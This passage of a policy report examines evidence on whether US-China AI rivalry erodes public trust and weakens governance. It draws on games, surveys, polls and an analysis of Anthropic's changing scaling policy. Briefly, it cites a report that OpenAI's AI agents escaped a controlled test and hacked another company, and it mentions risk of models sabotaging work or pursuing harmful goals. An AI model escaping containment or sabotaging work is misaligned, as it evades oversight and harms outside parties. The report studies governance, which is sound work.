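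- The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper.
- They completed the standard written record for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, they relied mainly on memory and on reports they had written for some clients.

The paper acknowledges most of these weaknesses. The three facilitators first listed lessons separately to reduce their influence on one another, and a fourth author who had not run any of the games then led a session to combine the lists. However, the facilitators had already been exchanging lessons for years.

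The games suggest that people who understand the dangers may still race, but they offer almost no evidence about whether broken promises reduce public trust, because no team plays the public. Dice rolls decide American elections, with adjustments for events such as mass unemployment, and AI became the deciding issue in only a few games, near the end.

By contrast, another experiment with language models includes trust but no race. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had three copies of the same model play a user, a developer and a regulator in a game much like that of Alalawi and colleagues. They ran the game with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with Mistral Large, a French model. Both are far behind today's best models.

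If the user adopts the system, the developer earns 4. Making the system safe costs the developer 0.5, and a regulator that enforces the rules fines an unsafe developer 1.5. A developer that expects the user to adopt should therefore comply if it thinks the chance of enforcement is greater than one in three. A safe system is worth 4 to the user, while an unsafe one is worth −0.4 in some versions and 0.8 in others.

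In the versions where even an unsafe system is worth 0.8 to the user, the user gains by adopting it no matter what the other players do. But when regulation was expensive, GPT-4o tended to refuse it, giving up a guaranteed gain. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned from recent writing in which people only partly trust AI. If so, its choices reflect common opinions about AI as well as the payoffs in the game.

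In another version, the user trusts the AI system only if the regulator has a good reputation. This led GPT-4o toward trust, enforcement and safe development, but trust stayed low with Mistral Large. The result depends so much on which model plays that it is a poor guide to how people would react. The game also has only one developer and no rival country.

None of the experiments described here paid human volunteers to race, which would be a better test. Researchers could have pairs of strangers play a simple race like the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, with real money at stake, and tell players at random that their opponent was either a foreigner or a fellow citizen. If players chose lower safety levels against foreigners, national rivalry would be the likely cause. If they chose the same levels, competition itself would look more important than nationality.

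### Arguments about a race

Race framing means presenting an AI policy question as a contest that one's country must win. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report an early test of it in a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release. All respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, while the others each read one of three short news articles, assigned at random.

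| Message | Argument | Person quoted | Effect on policy views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nationalist | The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | None found |
| Risks of an arms race | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Elon Musk | Less support for military AI |
| Common humanity | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking | None found |

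Respondents then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both.

The correlation between the two answers was −0.05. A correlation of −1 would mean that the more people supported one policy, the more they opposed the other, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Wanting to keep up with China therefore barely predicted whether someone also wanted to cooperate. Among people who had read about the risks of an arms race, the correlation was −0.12, which is still weak. Because the public liked both policies, leaders had room to pursue either, and public opinion in 2018 did little to force the US government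 to race.

The size of the one effect is uncertain. The online version of the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the warning about an arms race reduces agreement with military investment by 27%. But the summary of the full report says that support "slightly decreases", which doesn't fit a fall of 27%. Agreement may have fallen by 0.27 points on the answer scale, which someone then reported as a percentage. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives the correlations and checks for missing answers in this experiment, but not the size of the effect. The data are public, as Zhang and Dafoe (2019) note in *Appendix A*, so another researcher could settle the matter. Until then, it is safer to say that the message had a small effect.

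The nationalist message may have failed because the control group had also read that a race was beginning, so the experiment only compared a stronger race framing with a weaker one. Respondents may also have already seen China as a serious competitor. In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked some people about American AI research and others about Chinese AI research. About 46% rated American research above average or the best in the world, and 52% said the same of China's.

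The sample was also too small to rule out modest effects. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment would often miss a change of less than nine or ten percentage points. Participants also reported how much confidence they had in companies and governments to manage AI, but the analysis covers the messages' effects only on responses to the two policy statements, not on trust.

In a larger and more recent experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 adults in seven countries what kind of AI rules they wanted. The December 2025 survey used a conjoint design, in which people choose between packages with randomly varied features. Comparing many such choices shows how much each feature adds to a package's appeal.

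The packages were imaginary proposals for regulating AI that differed in three ways: whether they aimed to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals and chose one from each pair. Three pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

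Across all seven countries, a safety goal made people 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal than an innovation goal did. International rules added 2.9 points compared with national ones, as did government authority compared with rules developed by firms. The 12.5-point figure understates how often people preferred safety to innovation, because both proposals had the same goal in about 43% of pairs. When the goals differed, the results imply that about 61% chose safety. The same calculation implies that only about 53% chose international rules over national ones.

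The results behind the averages differ greatly between countries. In the table below, a positive number means people preferred the first option in the heading, and an asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation (points) | International over national (points) | Government over firms (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
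| Germany | 21.0 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| United States | 16.8 | 0.4* | 2.8 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 7.0 | −3.0* |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 4.6 | −2.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 5.4 | 1.6* |
| China | 1.3* | −4.0 | 10.5 |

Americans clearly preferred safety, even though their government emphasizes innovation. Race arguments had not removed that preference by the end of 2025. But China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were the only two of the seven countries whose respondents didn't favor international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their country's competitive position, as research on trade has found. That is plausible, but the two countries differ from the other five in many other ways, and a comparison of seven countries can't isolate the effect of rivalry.

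The questions about warfare come closest to the subject of an arms race. Before answering them, all respondents read that AI could bring advantages on the battlefield and that some people worry about arms races. The overall preference for international rules was 5.0 points for warfare, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. Thinking about an arms race may therefore make many people want international rules more. But respondents in the two countries most involved in the race did not favor international rules for military AI. Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

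None of the proposals said what a rival country would do. An American could choose safety without accepting that China might get ahead, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that support would remain after a warning about China. Researchers could find out by adding a fourth feature to the proposals, such as whether China adopts the same rules. This would also test whether the public favors competitor-contingent commitments. If support for strict rules fell sharply whenever China stayed out, the public would be asking for the same escape clause as some companies.

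Lundgren and Tallberg also looked at who supports regulation in general. They found no sign that distrust of technology firms leads people to demand binding rules. On a seven-point scale, support was 0.13 points higher among people with high trust in these firms than among people with low trust, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second analysis, which divided people into supporters and everyone else, there were slightly more supporters among those with high trust. On the seven-point scale, support was 0.63 points higher among people who saw AI as a serious risk than among those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

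This result needs caution because the researchers measured trust but didn't assign it at random, and they hadn't planned this analysis in advance. They also adjusted for how risky people thought AI was. If distrust of companies makes people see AI as riskier and therefore want regulation, the adjustment would hide part of the effect. But even without any adjustment, the correlation between trust in technology firms and support for regulation was only 0.04. The researchers also asked only whether AI "requires regulation", not whether the rules should be legally binding.

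Trust did seem to affect who people wanted to develop the rules. People with little trust in technology firms preferred government authority more strongly, as did people with more confidence in their own government. Distrust of companies may therefore help a government regulate them, but only if people have some confidence in that government. Someone who distrusts both may want regulation but have nobody they want in charge of it.

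### The missing test of trust

None of these experiments randomly assigns people to see race framing and then measures their trust, so none tests the claim's central causal link, from rivalry to lower public trust. Correlations in polls can't test it either, because people who worry about China may differ from others in many ways that also affect trust.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Four groups could read about the same AI company and its promise to test a model before release. In the first group's version, the company keeps its promise. In the other three, it releases the model untested and either gives no reason, blames an American competitor, or blames a Chinese one. All participants would then rate how much they trust the company and the government that oversees it.

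If people excuse broken promises for the sake of their country, trust should fall least when the company blames China. A similar fall in all three groups would suggest that people react to the broken promise regardless of the excuse. If blaming an American competitor had the same effect as blaming a Chinese one, competition in general would matter more than rivalry between nations. A fifth group could read that the company kept its promise despite being in a race with China, to test the effect of race framing without a broken promise.

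The researchers could also offer everyone an independent audit of the company and count how many people open it. The study would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. That is fewer people than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed. A single article can't reproduce years of news about China, though, so finding no effect would not rule one out.

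## What opinion polls show about rivalry, rules and trust

Polls can show what people would give up to stay ahead of China and whom they trust to make the rules, but they can't replace the missing experiment on trust. Most of these polls cover only the United States.

### How much Americans care about leading

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give one of the top two answers (54% to 34%), and people over 65 were more likely to do so than people under 30 (56% to 26%).

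Americans seem to consider competing with China on AI less important than other goals. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in September 2026 for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), and 64% said AI was developing too fast while 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said it of competing with China, the lowest figure for any goal in the article.

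RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% of 2,000 adults surveyed that spring rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 10 out of 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6. RAND concluded that Americans see AI as a contest their country must win. But someone who gives leadership a 10 might also give safety and jobs a 10, and RAND didn't ask which should come first.

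People's behavior also fits poorly with the idea of a nation determined to win. In the same survey, 38% rated their worry about China becoming the leader 10 out of 10. Yet RAND points out that only months earlier, a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek had become the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores.

Many people also seem to misjudge who is ahead. American public models are about three to four months ahead of Chinese ones, but in Pew's survey 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% saw them as level and 33% weren't sure. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) describes a poll by the London consultancy Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of them, including Canada, Britain and France, a clear majority thought China was ahead.

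This makes questions about "giving up the lead" harder to interpret. Someone who thinks China already leads may feel that the United States has no lead to give up, or that it has no time for safety rules.

### Rules at the price of the lead

Several pollsters have asked Americans to choose between safety and speed, or between safety and a lead in AI. Their samples differ in quality. Pollsters with probability panels, such as Pew, AP-NORC and Gallup, pick people at random and invite them to join. People sign themselves up for opt-in panels, so the members may be unusual in ways that weighting can't correct, and the usual margin of error understates the uncertainty.

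A poll's sponsor also affects how convincing its results are. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works to keep the United States technologically competitive. Strong support for safety is more convincing in a poll with that partner than in one from a group campaigning for regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll that the Human Artistry Campaign paid for. The campaign represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens.

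News organizations and polling firms have asked similar questions. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) covers a Fox News poll of registered voters, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) covers a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for the Politico Poll. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) gives some of the results, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary of others. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) covers a poll of 1,277 adults that Reuters and the polling company Ipsos conducted online a few days later. The last poll in the table is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

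The table gives each pollster's wording in quotation marks where the published account includes it and a paraphrase elsewhere.

| Poll | Account | Choice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, 2025 | Vigers and Lall | Keep safety and data rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or go as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Balara | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
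| Change Research, April 2026 | Swartz | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| Politico, September 2026 | Anadolu Agency | Pause because AI is "good enough", or keep building for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
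| Politico, September 2026 | Goddard | Whether it is acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk | Split |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Lange | Ensure that AI "is developed safely and responsibly", or stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Require independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |

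Politico's split looks like an exception, but Politico asked a harder question than most of the other pollsters. Gallup and Quinnipiac ask whether people would accept slower progress for the sake of safety, and don't mention a rival. Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos mention the race, but people can choose safety and still assume that a careful America will win. The AI Policy Institute says it paired most options with the strongest objection to them, but none of its forced choices, as its report describes them, requires people to accept a Chinese lead in exchange for regulation.

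Support for slowing AI development seems to depend a great deal on whether the question mentions falling behind. Reuters/Ipsos also asked whether slowing development would be good or bad, without mentioning falling behind, and 55% said good and 13% bad. Politico asked about slowing down and potentially falling behind, and respondents were split. The two polls were less than a week apart, so a change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the difference. Even within the Politico Poll, a pause was 17 points more popular than continuing when the question didn't mention falling behind.

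Change Research's result is harder to reconcile with Politico's, because Change Research did tell voters that China might take the lead, and a majority still wanted stricter rules. The most likely reason is that "stricter rules" is a milder policy than "slow down". A voter may doubt that rules would make the United States lose its lead, but slowing down almost by definition means falling behind. Differences in sample and timing may also have contributed, since Change Research questioned registered voters, Politico questioned all adults, and the polls were five months apart. By September, President Trump was openly opposing a slowdown on the grounds that China would benefit, which may have influenced some Republicans.

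In 2024, America's New Majority Project asked voters about AI policy, raised the possibility of China leading in AI, and then asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. The rise is only a rough measure of the effect of mentioning China, since the survey had no comparison group and some voters may have changed their answers because they could tell what the pollster was testing.

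Support for a policy can depend as much on the alternative offered as on the policy's drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. An activist and a lobbyist could each cite one of these results to make opposite claims about whether Americans want to stop AI.

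The polls suggest that a solid majority wants binding rules and will accept slower progress to get them. Support for a slowdown that would put China ahead is much less certain. Most people also reject the idea that they must choose between safety rules and a lead over other countries. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if that meant slower development, so at least 59% must have held both views (79 + 80 − 100). Zhang and Dafoe similarly found in 2018 that support for keeping up with China hardly predicted opposition to cooperating with it.

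### Where the parties divide

Republicans and Democrats differ less over AI safety than over the AI race between nations. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep the safety rules, and the AI Policy Institute found that 82% and 77% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. In Pew's survey, the two parties differed by 20 points on the importance of American leadership in AI.

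The AI Policy Institute's figures show a larger partisan gap on questions about rivals, although the institute calls partisan differences "negligible". For example, Republicans were 11 points more likely to support export controls and 6 points less likely to support coordinating standards with allies.

The Politico Poll found a similar pattern. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% and 40%. Rivalry might therefore make governance harder, even if it had no effect on trust, by dividing the parties over a policy they both like. Safety rules have not divided them in this way so far. Swartz reports that more Republicans favored stricter regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing the lead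 to China.

### Whom Americans trust

Americans have little confidence in the people who run AI companies or in the politicians who oversee them. The table adds results from EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and from a 2025 survey in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

| Subject of the question | Account | Favorable | Unfavorable |
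| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | 24% | 74% |
| Trump's handling of AI, September 2026 | Ortutay and Sanders; AP-NORC | 31% | 67% |
| Trump's handling of AI, November 2026 (registered voters) | EconoTimes | 26% | 56% |
| Trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, 2025 | Pew Research Center | 44% | 47% |

The two results on Trump don't show that disapproval fell between September and November, because the polls covered different populations. They also differed in how many respondents gave no opinion, with 2% in AP-NORC's poll and 18% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that EconoTimes cites.

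In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026).

Neither party has the public's confidence on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In April, however, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would, leaving only 3% who did not choose either. A poll that makes people choose a party can hide how many trust neither.

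People can distrust company leaders and still believe some of what they say. In the Politico Poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill everyone believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. This fits the idea that people more readily believe a warning that might bring regulation and scare off customers than a promise that the product is safe. But those who see the warnings as marketing don't think they hurt the company, because a frightening product may also sound powerful.

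These questions all measure something looser than trust in the sense of relying on someone without checking. A person can disapprove of Trump's AI policy and still assume that federal inspectors do their jobs. Gallup came closer when it asked who should test AI systems for safety before release. Most people wanted someone other than the developer to check, with 72% choosing independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company.

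### Trust in the United States, China and the European Union

Foreigners' trust matters because frontier models affect people who have no say in how Washington or Beijing governs those models. Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted each of three powers to regulate AI effectively (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). Across the countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China.

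The next year's results appear to reverse that order, but they cover a different group of countries. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) describes a Pew survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. Across seven middle-income countries, including Bangladesh, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, a median of 43% trusted China on AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. The earlier median covered 25 countries of many kinds, so comparing the two can't show that the world has switched from trusting Europe to trusting China.

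Pew's Moira Fagan linked the results to views of China, which have improved in many middle-income countries over the past year. If that is the reason, people are judging China as a country more than its AI rules, which few of them can know in detail. A trade dispute or a war could then change these figures even if neither power changed how it governs AI.

Respondents in most of the countries Public First polled put China ahead in AI, but China still trailed on trust, according to Constantin. Winning the AI race, or seeming to win it, does not by itself persuade foreigners that the winner will govern AI well.

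Opinion inside China is much harder to measure. The best evidence here is Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, in which Chinese respondents strongly preferred government authority to rules developed by firms. Chinese citizens may really trust their government to control AI, but anyone who doubts it has reason to be careful and gains nothing by telling a stranger. Foreign researchers must also work through licensed local firms, officials can block sensitive questions, and online samples tend to miss older and rural people.

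The conjoint design reduces the problem because respondents never had to criticize anyone, but a cautious person can still pick the package that puts the government in charge. A direct comparison of "trust in government on AI" in the two countries would therefore reflect differences in free speech as much as differences in trust.

### Whether distrust raises or lowers support for rules

The last step in the claim is that lower trust makes governance harder. The American polls seem to contradict it. In Quinnipiac's survey, 74% expressed little or no trust in AI companies' leaders and 86% supported independent safety standards, so at least 60% must have done both. Distrust of companies doesn't stop people from wanting rules, but the overlap doesn't show that distrust makes them want rules, since the 24% who trust the leaders may support the standards just as strongly.

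*Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) offers a better test because it compares people who trust more with people who trust less. It uses a 2023 national survey of Americans, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. People who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions, while people who trusted the government more were more inclined to support them. People who saw greater risks in AI also wanted more regulation.

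Distrust of companies and distrust of government therefore seem to pull in opposite directions, which partly supports the view that distrust can help.

Lundgren and Tallberg found almost no link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, perhaps because they asked a milder question than the AIMS survey did. People who trust the companies can still accept that AI needs regulation, but they have more reason to oppose the measures AIMS asked about, such as slowing development or banning some systems. Both results are correlations, so neither can show that a fall in trust would change anyone's mind about the rules.

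Republicans have been more likely than Democrats to trust the US government to regulate AI, but less likely to want stricter rules. In 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew findings reported by IT-Online, a South African news site. In the October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats wanted stricter federal regulation. This is puzzling if trust in government raises support for rules, because Republicans should then want them more.

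People probably mean two different things by "trust in government." A Democrat may have no faith in the Trump administration on AI and still believe that a federal agency, under a proper law, could restrain AI companies. Distrust of the people in office can increase demand for binding rules, since a law limits what they can neglect. Distrust of government as such would be more damaging, because someone who thinks every agency ends up serving the industry has little reason to want another one.

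Rivalry could affect either kind. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, complained that the administration was letting companies do whatever they wanted, and asked why the country couldn't be more humane instead of copying China. She didn't expect the Democrats to do better and thought everyone in Washington was out for themselves. One interview can't show what the public thinks, but it illustrates how a government that cites China as a reason not to regulate could lose the trust of people who want regulation.

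As O'Neill's argument suggests, the government will also need some trust after a law passes. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. But if people think the officials in charge side with the companies, a safety certificate will reassure few of them, even if many supported the law.

### Whether rivalry caused the distrust

A single poll records what people think at one moment, and Americans have many reasons to distrust AI companies that don't involve China. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 74% said the same of competition from foreign workers. Lange mentions OpenAI's disclosure that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and an Anthropic researcher who resigned over the danger to humanity. These concerns could have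 produced the same distrust without a foreign rival.

Republicans care more than Democrats about leading in AI, and in 2025 they also trusted the government more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if concern about the race lowered trust. But Republicans probably trusted the government mainly because a Republican was president, so the pattern might have been different had Harris won, even with the same rivalry. Pollsters could better test whether concern about the race affects trust by comparing people within the same party.

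Repeated surveys are more useful, although the available series are short. Napolitan News Service (2026) has asked registered voters three times whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America.

| Date | Good | Bad | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | 35% | 34% | +1 |
| July 2025 | 48% | 28% | +20 |
| March 2026 | 39% | 39% | 0 |

Opinion peaked in July 2025, far above its level two years before, even though DeepSeek had by then alarmed Washington and the White House had published a plan for "global AI dominance". Goodwill therefore doesn't simply fall as rivalry grows. Opinion then became 20 points less favorable in eight months, too large a drop to be chance. The rivalry continued throughout, so either something else changed or the effect took time. Someone can also think ChatGPT is good for America without trusting OpenAI or Congress.

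Polls repeated over shorter periods mostly show noise. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), favorable views of AI rose from 42% to 46% between September and October, while unfavorable views fell from 51% to 45%, a net swing of 10 points. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a swing of eight points. Reuters/Ipsos reported that the share who saw AI as harmful to society rose from 36% to 39% between August and September, a change small enough to be due to chance. Quinnipiac found little change between March and September 2026 in whether people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

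The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, used a more promising design. It put the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July. More waves would help, especially if they included questions about trust in companies and about who is winning the race.

In the most informative survey, researchers would interview the same people before and after a company dropped a safety commitment, and ask whether they had heard about it. Suppose trust in the company fell from 30% to 20% among those who had heard and from 30% to 27% among those who had not. The broken promise could then plausibly account for about seven of the ten points. To link those seven points to rivalry between nations, researchers would still need to know whether the company dropped the commitment because of competition with China.

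## What AI companies have done with their safety commitments

Anthropic's promise to pause is the best case for checking whether competition with China leads companies to weaken their safety commitments. The company published each version of the promise and explained the most important change at length, so readers can compare its stated reasons with its conduct.

### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

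Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The plan required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would stop developing and releasing more capable models until they were. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, which it first applied in May 2025, includes filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft.

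Anthropic's promise had an exception for rivals from the start. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Center for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Many people read the promise as unconditional, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

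Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that it had broken a few of the detailed rules, according to its own history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then doubled the permitted interval between tests to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. The precise rules made the lapses easy to identify, but the company could prevent some of them by relaxing the rules.

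### What replaced the promise

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. *Version 3.0* separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons and publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

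The industry recommendations are much more demanding. For the most capable models, they include security strong enough to resist theft by powerful states. Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

A third part, Appendix A, contains competitor-contingent commitments.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
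| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

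The most likely situation falls between the first two rows. If even one competitor is close behind and is either careless or too secretive for Anthropic to tell how careful it is, neither commitment to delay applies. If Anthropic then relies heavily on the argument that others would create similar risks anyway, it must explain the comparison in its risk report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report, but they can approve a decision to go ahead.

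Anthropic's old policy was also conditional, but it required the company to meet its own high standard unless it could identify a careless rival. The new policy requires this only if Anthropic has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. The commitment therefore no longer applies when Anthropic doesn't know whether they are.

The first two commitments also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. A model that could help make a biological weapon wouldn't trigger a delay unless it also met that definition. In Version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. By Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the test was whether models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether the pace of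 AI progress had doubled, plausibly because AI was doing the research.

Doubling the pace of AI progress is a demanding test. If computing power and better methods each improve AI threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years' progress in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Under the July version, AI could also be speeding up research dramatically without passing this test, if other causes were slowing overall progress by as much.

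Some of the later changes strengthened the policy. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix didn't cover, which allows caution but doesn't require it. A more useful change that month let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which makes hidden problems more likely to come out. In July, Anthropic narrowed access to the complete risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, but required itself to disclose where it had removed material from the public version.

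### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic mainly argues that one company's pause may achieve little if others continue, because the danger to society depends on all developers together. It says the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

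But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It weakened the promise because it expected to face such a choice, not because a particular Chinese or American competitor had forced one on it.

A better explanation for the timing may be that Anthropic's models were approaching the company's own thresholds. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its latest model had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research, but added that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Passing that threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation, although Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

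In the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Anthropic would face this ambiguity even without competitors. The other two reasons were an "anti-regulatory political climate" and safeguards that one company would struggle to build alone. Meeting the highest security standard in a RAND report, for instance, would probably require help from national security agencies.

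Foreign rivalry has a different role in each of the company's public explanations.

| Statement | Main pressure | Role of other countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Other AI developers | No country named; states appear as possible thieves of models |
| Anthropic's announcement, February 2026 | Ambiguous tests, weak regulation and safeguards too hard for one company | American policy now favors competitiveness |
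| Amodei's first pacing essay, September 2026 | Commercial incentives | Coordination with authoritarian governments is the last of three steps |
| Amodei's second pacing essay, November 2026 | Commercial competition | Authoritarian states must not build AI first, so development can't stop |

Anthropic therefore cited foreign rivalry as a reason not to stop AI development, but not directly as a reason for weakening its promise. The "other developers" could include Chinese ones, and the political climate may reflect competition with China. Anthropic also argues elsewhere that democracies must lead in AI. The documents don't rule out competition with China as a cause, but they give much more support to a mixture of commercial competition and weak regulation.

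Some critics also blame AI companies for weak regulation. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that the companies had stalled meaningful laws for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary promises binding. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for rules that bind everyone. Amodei has since proposed such rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow.

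### Who lost trust in Anthropic

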